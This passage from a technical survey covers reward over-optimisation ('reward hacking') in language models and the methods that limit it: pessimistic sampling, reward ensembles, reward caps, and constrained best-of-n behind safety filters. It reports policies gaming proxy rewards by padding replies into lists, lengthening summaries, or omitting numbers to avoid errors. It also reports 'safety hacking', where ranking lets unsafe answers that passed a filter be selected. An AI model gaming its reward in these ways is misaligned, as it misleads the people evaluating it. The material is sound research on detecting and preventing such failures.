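4. If it accepts none, it returns one more draw from the reference policy. In the experiments, the team used best-of-n as the fallback instead.

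The earlier example of a question with three answers shows the effect. The typical answer has a reference probability of 0.69, and its proxy and true rewards are both 1. The better answer has a reference probability of 0.30, and both its rewards are 2. The worthless answer has a reference probability of 0.01, a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of 0.

| β | λ | Typical answer | Better answer | Worthless answer | Mean true reward |
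| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.469 | 0.504 | 0.027 | 1.48 |
| 0.32 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.938 | 0.063 | 1.88 |
| 0.1 | 1.71 | 0 | 0.871 | 0.129 | 1.74 |
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At β = 0.32, the program never accepts the typical answer, accepts the better one half the time, and always accepts the worthless one. The better answer is 30 times as common as the worthless one, so it makes up 94% of the output. The program needs about six draws on average to accept an answer. The mean true reward is 1.88, higher than the best results from the KL penalty (1.51) and best-of-n (1.79) on this question. But at β = 0.01 the method returns only the worthless answer, so it still depends on a good choice of β.

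The method does make the choice independent of computation, because β fixes the policy that the program approximates. Drawing more answers makes λ more accurate and makes the program less likely to reject every answer, but it does not change that policy. At β = 0.32, the method raises no answer's probability by more than a factor of 6.25, whether it draws 50 answers or 50,000. The corresponding limit for best-of-n is n.

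Once n is large enough, the regret is at most about

√(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β.

The best choice, β = ε/√C, makes all three terms equal to √(C · ε²), so the method matches the lower bound up to a constant. With C = 2 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 0.04, compared with 0.11 for best-of-n. This takes on the order of 140 draws. True quality can still fall as n grows if it starts above the level that the bound guarantees, but it can't fall below that level.

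Rejection sampling also needs far fewer draws with the chi-squared penalty than with KL. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, approximating the KL-regularised optimum can take about e^10, or 22,000, draws. Approximating the chi-squared optimum takes on the order of 10, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Results on mathematics and science questions

The team tested four reward models and five policies with 2 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, college mathematics and chemistry questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU, and 512 problems from MATH. They generated about 20,000 answers per question and sampled repeatedly from these. The table gives the relative change in GSM8K accuracy compared with a single draw when both methods could use up to 8,192 answers.

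| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-n | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism | Mistral 7B, best-of-n | Mistral 7B, pessimism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAssistant (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +0.9% | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Llama (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ArmoRM (8 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

Pessimism helped most with the weakest reward model. With the OpenAssistant model, best-of-n lowered Mistral's accuracy on MATH by 20.1%, while pessimism raised it by 10.3%. But with ArmoRM, best-of-n beat pessimism by over 10 points on GSM8K, far more than the standard errors of about 1.8 points. ArmoRM separates right answers from wrong ones well. On one question the team examined, its highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a right one, so drawing more answers could only help.

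The comparison favours pessimism because the team tuned β but fixed n at 8,192. When they tuned n as well, best-of-n did about as well as pessimism. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the tasks having only right and wrong answers, a setting in which their theory predicts that tuned best-of-n will be close to optimal. The experiments therefore confirm that pessimism protects against an excessive n, but they don't test its predicted advantage over best-of-n with a well-chosen n. A trial on 128 AlpacaEval questions, where answer quality varies by degrees, was too noisy to distinguish the methods.

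### The challenge from win rate

Adam Block, a co-author of that paper, later co-wrote a more favourable analysis of best-of-n, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). It measures success by win rate, which is how often the method's answer is truly better than a fresh draw from the reference policy, with ties counting half. It measures the reward model by its pairwise error e, which is roughly how often the model ranks two of the reference policy's answers in the wrong order.

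They argue that these measures fit practice better. Preference data show which of two answers people prefer, but not by how much. Squared error also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten changes ε but not which answer best-of-n picks.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the win-rate regret of best-of-n is at most

n · e + C/n.

With C = 2 and e = 0.001, this is lowest at about n = 45, where it is 0.09. They also prove a lower bound that matches their general result for best-of-n up to a logarithmic factor, so no method can do much better than best-of-n with the right n. But n · e keeps growing with n and reaches 0.5 at n = 500, so best-of-n can still be badly over-optimised when n is too large.

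The two analyses reach different conclusions because win rate doesn't measure how much better one answer is than another. Suppose one in 10,000 answers to a prompt is brilliant, with a reward of 1, while ordinary good answers have a reward of 0.01. A method that returns an answer better than 99% of the others, but misses the brilliant one, has a win rate of about 99% but gets only 1% of the possible reward. The proof that best-of-n is suboptimal for average reward relies on such rare answers.

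Win rate may be the better measure for the style of a chatbot's replies, and AlpacaEval already uses it. For safety, it can hide how severe a failure is, because a clumsy reply and a dangerous one each count as one loss. Average reward can score the dangerous reply much lower, but comparisons alone do not determine what that score should be. Sriraman and Block also prove that low pairwise error does not guarantee low regret in average reward. A developer who wants to protect against rare, severe failures therefore needs information about severity as well as rankings.

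One proposed method for preventing over-optimisation of win rate is simpler than rejection sampling. It draws n answers, keeps the n/M with the highest scores, and returns one of those at random. With M = 16 and n = 1,600, it chooses among the top 100. Its regret bound has M in place of n, plus a 1/n term. With M = 16, a bad answer that appears once in 5,000 draws makes up at most about 0.3% of the output, however large n is.

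Sriraman and Block construct cases in which chi-squared pessimism has arbitrarily many times the win-rate regret of this method. But their paper is entirely theoretical, and M still needs tuning. They expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice wherever developers can tune n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes another pessimistic form of best-of-n, inspired by random network distillation, and proves that it beats the ordinary version in a simplified model.

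### Adjusting caution to each prompt

The GSM8K results suggest that the right amount of caution depends on the case. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) sets the amount for each prompt using the distribution of proxy rewards. It calls the distribution heavy-tailed if many answers score close to the maximum and light-tailed if very few do. This differs from the usual meaning of these terms, which concerns how common extreme values are.

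The analysis scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and models the probability that an answer scores within u of the maximum as u^(1/κ). At κ = 0.2, only one answer in 100,000 scores above 0.9, compared with 63% at κ = 5. When κ is small, the analysis favours pursuing high scores aggressively, because any gain depends on finding these rare answers. When κ is large, high scores are common, and pursuing them further adds more risk than reward.

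The program estimates κ with a standard statistic called the Hill estimator. It takes the K highest of the n scores, usually with K = √n, and averages

log((1 − next highest score) / (1 − score)).

For example, if the top two scores are 0.9 and 0.8 and the next is 0.6, the estimate is (log 4 + log 2)/2, or about 1.04. The program then sets

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is the median estimate across prompts. It draws one of the n answers with probability proportional to

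[1 + (α − 1) · r/T]^(1/(α − 1)),

where the temperature T controls the overall strength of selection. As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weighting of the KL-regularised optimum. At α = 2 it is a straight line. With T = 0.1, an answer scoring 1 gets 148 times the weight of one scoring 0.5 under the exponential, 2.9 times at α = 1.5, and 1.8 times at α = 2.

Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH with three small policies, and on general instructions from AlpacaFarm, where they used a reward model in place of human preferences. As n rose from 1 to 1,024, best-of-n typically improved and then got worse, while pessimism levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher true rewards than pessimism, without the later decline seen with best-of-n.

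However, the pessimistic baseline may have been too weak. Hsu and colleagues' formula for it omits the constant λ, so it never excludes low-scoring answers and gives an answer scoring 1 at most twice the weight of one scoring 0.5. On the question with three answers, such a weighting raises the mean true reward to at most 1.43, compared with 1.88 for the original method. If the experiments used this formula, that would help explain why pessimism levelled off so early.

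The shape of the distribution also cannot show whether the high scores are correct. If the reward model greatly overrates one rare answer, that answer produces a light tail, and the method relies more on the reward model when it should rely on it less. Hsu and colleagues also note that the estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 answers and can be wrong when the distribution has several peaks.

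### Finding the point at which to stop

A developer who can obtain some true rewards can measure where over-optimisation begins. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes HedgeTune, a program that finds the n at which the average true reward peaks. It needs a set of answers with both proxy and true rewards, and a developer could get the true rewards by scoring the set once with an expensive judge.

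The program converts each proxy reward to a rank u between 0 and 1, as in the derivation of the KL formula for best-of-n. The average true reward is then the integral of R(u) · n · u^(n−1), where R(u) is the true reward at rank u. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives

∫ R(u) · (1 + n · log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

At n = 10, the factor in brackets is positive for roughly the top 10% of answers and negative for the rest. So if those top answers are truly better than the ones just below them, the derivative is positive and a larger n helps.

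Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the average true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, which would make the peak easy to find. The theorem is false as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for the top 0.01% of answers by proxy reward, 0 for the rest of the top 1%, 1 for the rest of the top 10%, and 0 for all others. The average is 0.09 at n = 1, 0.71 at n = 25, 0.06 at n = 500 and 0.99 at n = 50,000. The theorem does hold if true reward, as a function of rank by proxy reward, has at most one turning point. This covers the common case in which higher proxy scores mean better answers up to some level and worse ones beyond it.

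The team also tuned soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/T). In one test, they generated 60,000 summaries of a single post and reversed the proxy's ranking for the top 5%. From about n = 50, tuned soft best-of-n earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. In a second test, they trained proxies with 44 million parameters on preferences from a larger reward model. Tuning n or T kept the true reward at its peak where over-optimisation occurred, but the best setting was no selection where the proxy was misleading from the start.

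### Preferences that no single score can express

All of these methods assume that each answer has one true reward, but a group's preferences may not fit this assumption. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle.

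*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) uses a model that predicts the outcome of comparing two answers instead of scoring each answer alone. Its method, Best-of-Nash, draws n answers, compares every pair, and finds a Nash equilibrium, which is a mixture of answers that no candidate would beat more than half the time. For the cycle above, it returns each answer a third of the time. With 64 answers, the method needs 2,016 comparisons. A second version finds the mixture faster but needs the same number of comparisons.

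With 64 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Best-of-Nash raised the win rate against reference answers from 62.9% to 73.5% on summaries. On two sets of general instructions, it raised the win rate from 44.1% to 68.8% and from 23.9% to 48.8%. Another language model judged the answers to 100 prompts from each set.

The guarantee is much weaker than the one for scored answers. The regret measure that Hosseini and colleagues use is at most about ε times the largest coverage coefficient of any policy, where ε is now the error of the pairwise model. They prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. The largest coefficient is 1 divided by the probability of the rarest possible answer. If that probability is one in a million, the guarantee is informative only when ε is below about one in a million, and free text contains far rarer answers.

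## Reward ensembles, reward caps and safety filters

Pessimistic sampling leaves the reward model unchanged and limits how far a search can optimise against it. A developer can also change the score itself, for example by combining several reward models or capping extreme rewards.

### Combining several reward models

Two reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds make partly different mistakes. If only one of them overrates an answer, the others can outvote it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models at a time and compared three ways of turning their scores into one:

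- **Mean:** the average score.
- **Worst case:** the lowest score.
- **Uncertainty penalty:** the average score minus λ times the variance of the scores.

If three reward models score one candidate 2, 2 and 8, and another 3, 3 and 3, the first has the higher mean, 4 to 3, because of one high score. Ranking by the lowest score selects the second candidate, 3 to 2. A third rule subtracts λ times the variance from the mean. The first candidate's scores have a variance of (4 + 4 + 16)/3 = 8, so with λ = 0.5 its penalised score is 4 − 4 = 0, below the second candidate's 3. With λ = 0.1 its penalised score is 3.2, and the first candidate is selected. Using the lowest score or the larger penalty gives the right choice if the 8 is a mistake, but rejects a good answer if the 8 is accurate and the other two models scored it too low.

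The experiments followed Gao's design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Human annotators often disagree on a quarter of comparisons, so the team also trained reward models on data with 25% of the labels reversed. With 44-million-parameter reward models, using an ensemble instead of a single model raised the final gold reward of best-of-n by about 30% when the labels were exact and about 75% when they were noisy. Neither cautious rule over-optimised at any n up to 12,500, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

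Win rates are more informative than percentages of a reward score. The table shows how often the gold model scored an ensemble's final answer higher than a single reward model's.

| Reward models | Labels | Method | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 44 million | Exact | Best-of-n | 54.9% | 57.1% | 57.2% |
| 44 million | Noisy | Best-of-n | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
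| 1.3 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| 44 million | Exact | PPO | 58.1% | 59.4% | 60.2% |
| 44 million | Noisy | PPO | 60.2% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Noisy | PPO | 56.2% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

Most of the benefit came from using several reward models rather than one. The rule for combining them mattered less, except for PPO with the larger reward models. The PPO figures vary by about 3 points depending on which single model is used for comparison. Four models did nearly as well as five and clearly better than three.

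Without a KL penalty, PPO still over-optimised under the cautious rules, though less than with a single reward model. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 stopped this without noticeably reducing performance. PPO with a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which considerably reduced the final gold reward. Disagreement between ensemble members helps to explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5 times when PPO optimised the mean score, but only about 20% with the uncertainty penalty. A policy trained on the mean evidently moves towards answers that some members score too highly.

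Choosing the reward model that performs best on held-out comparisons does not remove the need for an ensemble. In one set of five reward models, optimising against the one with the highest validation loss did not lead to over-optimisation, while optimising against some with lower losses did.

### Errors that every member shares

Reversing labels at random is a mild test, because the five models do not all learn the same false rule from random mistakes. But human judgements can be consistently wrong, for example by favouring long answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained ensembles on human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion.

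Coste's reward models all started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times for each task. This let them compare ensembles built from different pretrained models with ensembles built from a single one.

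The 25 reward models for each task were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed on answers selected by optimisation. In best-of-16 selection, two models with different pretraining gave different answers the top score more than half the time, for both summaries and helpful dialogue. Models with the same pretraining agreed more, so one model's scores were less likely to reveal another's errors.

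For summaries, best-of-n with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the supervised model's output in 85.3% of comparisons, as judged by a larger reward model trained on the same data. An ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members differed in pretraining raised it to 90%. Ensembles also did better than single models when a prompted PaLM 2 model was the judge, but its ratings revealed more reward hacking in the reinforcement learning runs than the larger reward model's scores had.

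Ensembles with varied pretraining did not prevent several obvious hacks. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's replies were lists. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries and led the policy to copy longer passages from the source. In a separate task that rewarded only factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with few claims contains few errors.

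All the ensemble members had learned the same associations, so their scores agreed and an uncertainty penalty had no effect. If three reward models all score a padded list 8, the mean, the worst case and the penalised score are also 8. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, which is where optimisation takes the policy.

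Combining scores also requires a common scale. Preference training determines only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so one reward model may add 5 to every score for a prompt without changing its predictions. That model's scores would then have no effect under the worst-case rule. Eisenstein's team prevented this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

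*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains both results mathematically. It treats each reward model as a random draw from all the models that a training procedure might produce. As the number of ensemble members m grows, their average score approaches the procedure's own average, and the gold reward of the policy that is optimal for the ensemble's score approaches a limit at a rate of 1/√m. If the procedure's errors average to zero, the policy approaches the one that is optimal for the gold reward. If the procedure favours lists, adding members only brings the policy closer to the one that is optimal for a score that favours lists.

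The rate is less reassuring under strong optimisation, because the proof multiplies the error in the score by a constant that can be as large as e^(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest absolute reward. For R = 1 and β = 0.1 this constant is nearly 5 billion, so the theorem does not show that an ensemble of five or even five hundred members is enough.

A more practical result in the same paper starts from the optimal policy for a proxy r, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by the weight exp(r/β)/Z. These weights average 1 under the reference policy, so the gain in gold reward is the covariance, over the reference policy's answers, between the gold reward and the weight. A developer who can get gold scores for a sample of the reference policy's answers can therefore estimate this covariance for several reward models or ensembles and choose the best one before training any policy.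 The estimate needs many more samples when β is small, because a few high-scoring answers then have most of the total weight.

### Uncertainty from one reward model

Running five reward models costs five times as much as running one. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate the uncertainty from a single reward model. Their method, AdvPO, relies on the fact that the last step of a reward model is linear: the score is a weighted sum of the features φ in its last layer. The uncertainty of an answer's score is proportional to

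√(φᵀ M⁻¹ φ),

where M adds up, over the training comparisons, the products of the feature differences between the two answers. If many training pairs differed in a certain feature, the data pin down its weight and the uncertainty is small. If hardly any did, the weight could be far off. AdvPO trains the policy on the reward it would earn under the least favourable weights that still fit the data, compared with the reward of a set of reference answers. In evaluations with human assistance on Anthropic's dialogue data and Reddit summaries, the method reduced over-optimisation and improved the policy's answers.

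Eisenstein and colleagues note that methods of this kind account for uncertainty from having too few comparisons, but assume that the reward model's features are adequate. If the model represents a useful list and a padded one in nearly the same way, its reward estimate for the padded list can be wrong even when the estimated uncertainty is low.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces BSPO, which steers the policy away from text unlike the reward model's training data. BSPO models which next tokens are plausible in that data. During reinforcement learning, it gives tokens outside this support a low value and leaves the values of the others unchanged. This discourages the policy from producing text for which the reward model's scores are unreliable. Dai and colleagues prove that the policy improves steadily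 until it is the best one within the support, as measured by the learned reward. In their experiments, BSPO prevented over-optimisation better than competing methods. It does not correct errors in the training data, such as a preference among annotators for long answers, because those answers would be both well supported and overrated.

### Capping the reward

A cap needs neither an ensemble nor an estimate of uncertainty. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, tested caps with ARGS, a decoding method whose name stands for alignment as reward-guided search. At each step, ARGS takes the language model's most likely next tokens, usually 10 in these experiments, and asks a reward model to score the text so far with each one added. It then picks the token with the highest value of

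log(probability) + (1/β) · reward.

The team used ARGS with Qwen3-8B on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 then compared 300 of the answers with the model's ordinary output. At a reward strength 1/β of 0.5, the method worked without a cap. At higher strengths, up to 2, the average reward kept rising, but the share of comparisons that ARGS won or tied fell below 40%. Capping each token's reward at 5 lowered the average reward but raised that share, and a cap of 2 prevented reward hacking at every strength tested.

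A cap helps because it limits how far a high reward can override the language model's probabilities. If rewards lie between 0 and the cap B, ARGS can choose a token only if the most likely token is at most e^(B/β) times as probable. At 1/β = 2, this factor is about 55 for a cap of 2 and about 22,000 for a cap of 5, so the looser cap still allows tokens that are extremely improbable under the language model.

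A similar limit holds for the KL-regularised optimum. With rewards between 0 and B, the normalising constant Z is at least 1, so no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of e^(B/β), and the KL divergence is at most B/β. A plain cap sets no lower limit on rewards, so it guarantees these bounds only if the rewards are never negative.

In the earlier question with three possible answers, the proxy rewards were 1, 2 and 3 for the typical, better and worthless answers, and the mean true reward at β = 0.25 was 0.71. A cap of 2 gives the better and worthless answers the same score, so the better one stays 30 times as common as the worthless one at any β, and the mean true reward at β = 0.25 rises to 1.90. But if the third answer deserved its 3, the cap would still score it the same as the second, and the policy would almost never give the best answer. A cap of 1 would give all three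 answers the same score and remove the benefit of optimisation.

The loss also appears in the experiments on a set of questions from Reddit. A cap lowered the average reward of controlled decoding, the value-guided method of Mudgal and colleagues, from 3.10 to 2.96, about the same as the unguided model's 2.95. It left the average reward of ARGS almost unchanged (3.29 against 3.26).

Wang and colleagues therefore propose reshaping the rewards within the limits. They prove that, if rewards must lie between 0 and B, the best choice is to give B to every answer above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The right threshold for a prompt equals the average reward that the resulting policy earns, and about 10 sampled answers are enough to estimate it. In practice they replace the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve. This raised the average rewards on the Reddit questions to 3.40 for ARGS and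 3.37 for controlled decoding. In GPT-4's comparisons, the methods with reshaped rewards won or tied against the same methods with unshaped rewards about 67% of the time. This measure counts ties as successes, so two equally good methods would also exceed 50%.

The proof assumes that the original reward matches what the user wants. If the reward model overrates an answer enough to put it above the threshold, the answer gets the full B. The gain was also small when a very different reward model scored the results. With Skywork-Qwen as the guide and UltraRM as the judge, reshaping raised the average score from −4.58 to −4.52. These two public reward models scored the same answer highest out of ten for only 19.7% of prompts, so raising an answer's score under one need not raise it much under the other.

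### Fitting the weights of an ensemble

The ensembles of Coste and Eisenstein give every member an equal say. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, fit the weights on questions with known answers, and extend this to the reference policy by adjusting its temperature. With one reward model, the target distribution is proportional to

p₀(y)^α · exp(b · r(y)),

where b plays the part of 1/β. An α above 1 makes likely answers still more likely. For example, α = 2 turns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.69 and 0.31. An α near 0 ignores the reference policy's preferences. The general version adds more reward models or language models, each with a weight of its own, and a language model's score for an answer is its log-probability.

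The program draws up to 200 answers from one language model, adds up each answer's weighted scores, and either samples an answer based on these totals or returns the one with the highest total. To fit the weights, it makes the same calculation on 200 calibration questions and adjusts the weights to raise the average gold reward. HedgeTune works similarly but tunes a single setting. The program's weights may become negative, which is useful when a scorer is reliably wrong. On multiple-choice science questions, the team added an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could control. When it did worse than random guessing, the fitted weight made its high scores count against an answer.

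In a second experiment, four small language models jointly scored answers to GSM8K problems. The table gives accuracy averaged over different numbers of draws. The best-of-n column gives the accuracy of the best of several scorers without fitted weights.

| Model that wrote the answers | One sample | Best-of-n | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 55.5% | 62.8% |
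| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 56.0% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 71.6% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% | 84.3% |

Fitted weights clearly beat equal weights for the three weaker models, largely because fitting gave the most weight to the most reliable scorer. For Gemma's answers, Phi-3.5-mini received a weight of 33.9 and Gemma itself about zero. But a single sample from Phi-3.5-mini was right more often than any of the weaker models using the whole ensemble. For Phi's own answers, fitted weights did no better than equal ones.

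Wang and colleagues also calculate how much correlated errors reduce accuracy. In their simplified model of a choice between two answers, each scorer alone is right 84% of the time if its average margin in favour of the right answer equals the margin's standard deviation. Five independent scorers together are right 98.7% of the time. If the correlation between their scores is 0.5, five scorers reach 90%, and adding more can't raise accuracy above 92%. Fitted weights can reduce the influence of scorers that duplicate one another, but they can't supply information that none of the scorers has. The method also needs gold rewards for calibration, and the team has not yet tried it on safety or on open-ended answers.

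### When a safety filter limits the search

Developers often handle safety separately from quality. A safety model first rejects answers that it classifies as harmful, and best-of-n then returns the remaining answer with the highest reward. A high reward therefore cannot override a rejection, whereas helpfulness could outweigh harm in a single combined score. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show how the two steps can fail together, which they call safety hacking. The filter wrongly passes a few unsafe answers, and the reward model may then give one of them the highest reward, so that best-of-n selects it.

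Suppose that 1% of all answers are unsafe, pass the filter, and score higher than any safe answer. Best-of-n then returns an unsafe answer whenever its batch contains one of these, which happens 99% of the time with 500 draws. Even if the unsafe answers don't always score higher, the chance of returning one still approaches certainty as n grows, provided very high rewards are sufficiently more common among them than among the safe answers that pass. A more accurate filter raises the n at which this happens but does not prevent it, so the filter's average accuracy is a poor guide to safety when n is large.

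In a simulation, 39% of answers were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter rejected the rest. The unsafe answers had a lower true reward (0.2 against 0.8), but the reward model's errors on them were five times as large. The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192 draws.

The effect was much smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues collected 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 harmful requests, filtered them with Llama Guard, and ranked the rest with the Beaver reward model. A separate classifier decided which answers counted as unsafe. As n rose from 1 to 256, the share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% to 13.4%. With Skywork, a newer reward model, the share fell to 6.8%.

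Both reward models ranked the same answers behind the same filter, so the difference comes entirely from the ranking. At n = 256, 1.6% of returned answers were unsafe because no safe answer had passed the filter. A further 11.7% with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork were unsafe because an unsafe answer had outscored every safe one. With a second filter, ShieldGemma, Beaver showed the same pattern but a smaller rise.

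The proposed remedy applies pessimistic sampling to the answers that pass the filter. If κ is the unsafe share of those answers and C is the coverage coefficient of the final policy, measured against the filtered answers, then the unsafe share of the output differs from κ by at most

√((C − 1) · κ · (1 − κ)).

In the simulation κ is 2.5%, so a policy with C = 2 returns an unsafe answer at most about 18% of the time, however many answers it draws. The bound limits how much the search can add to the filter's mistakes, but it does not reduce the original 2.5%.

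With Beaver, the remedy kept the unsafe share closer to that of a random choice among the filtered answers. With Skywork, it gave a higher unsafe share than ordinary best-of-n (8.7% against 6.8%), because Skywork tended to rank safe answers higher and the remedy weakened that preference. A developer therefore has to measure how the reward model ranks unsafe answers that pass the filter before deciding whether to use the remedy. The theory also assumes that the candidates are drawn independently. A tree search might steer more strongly than best-of-n towards unsafe answers that pass the filter, but Wachi and colleagues did not test this.
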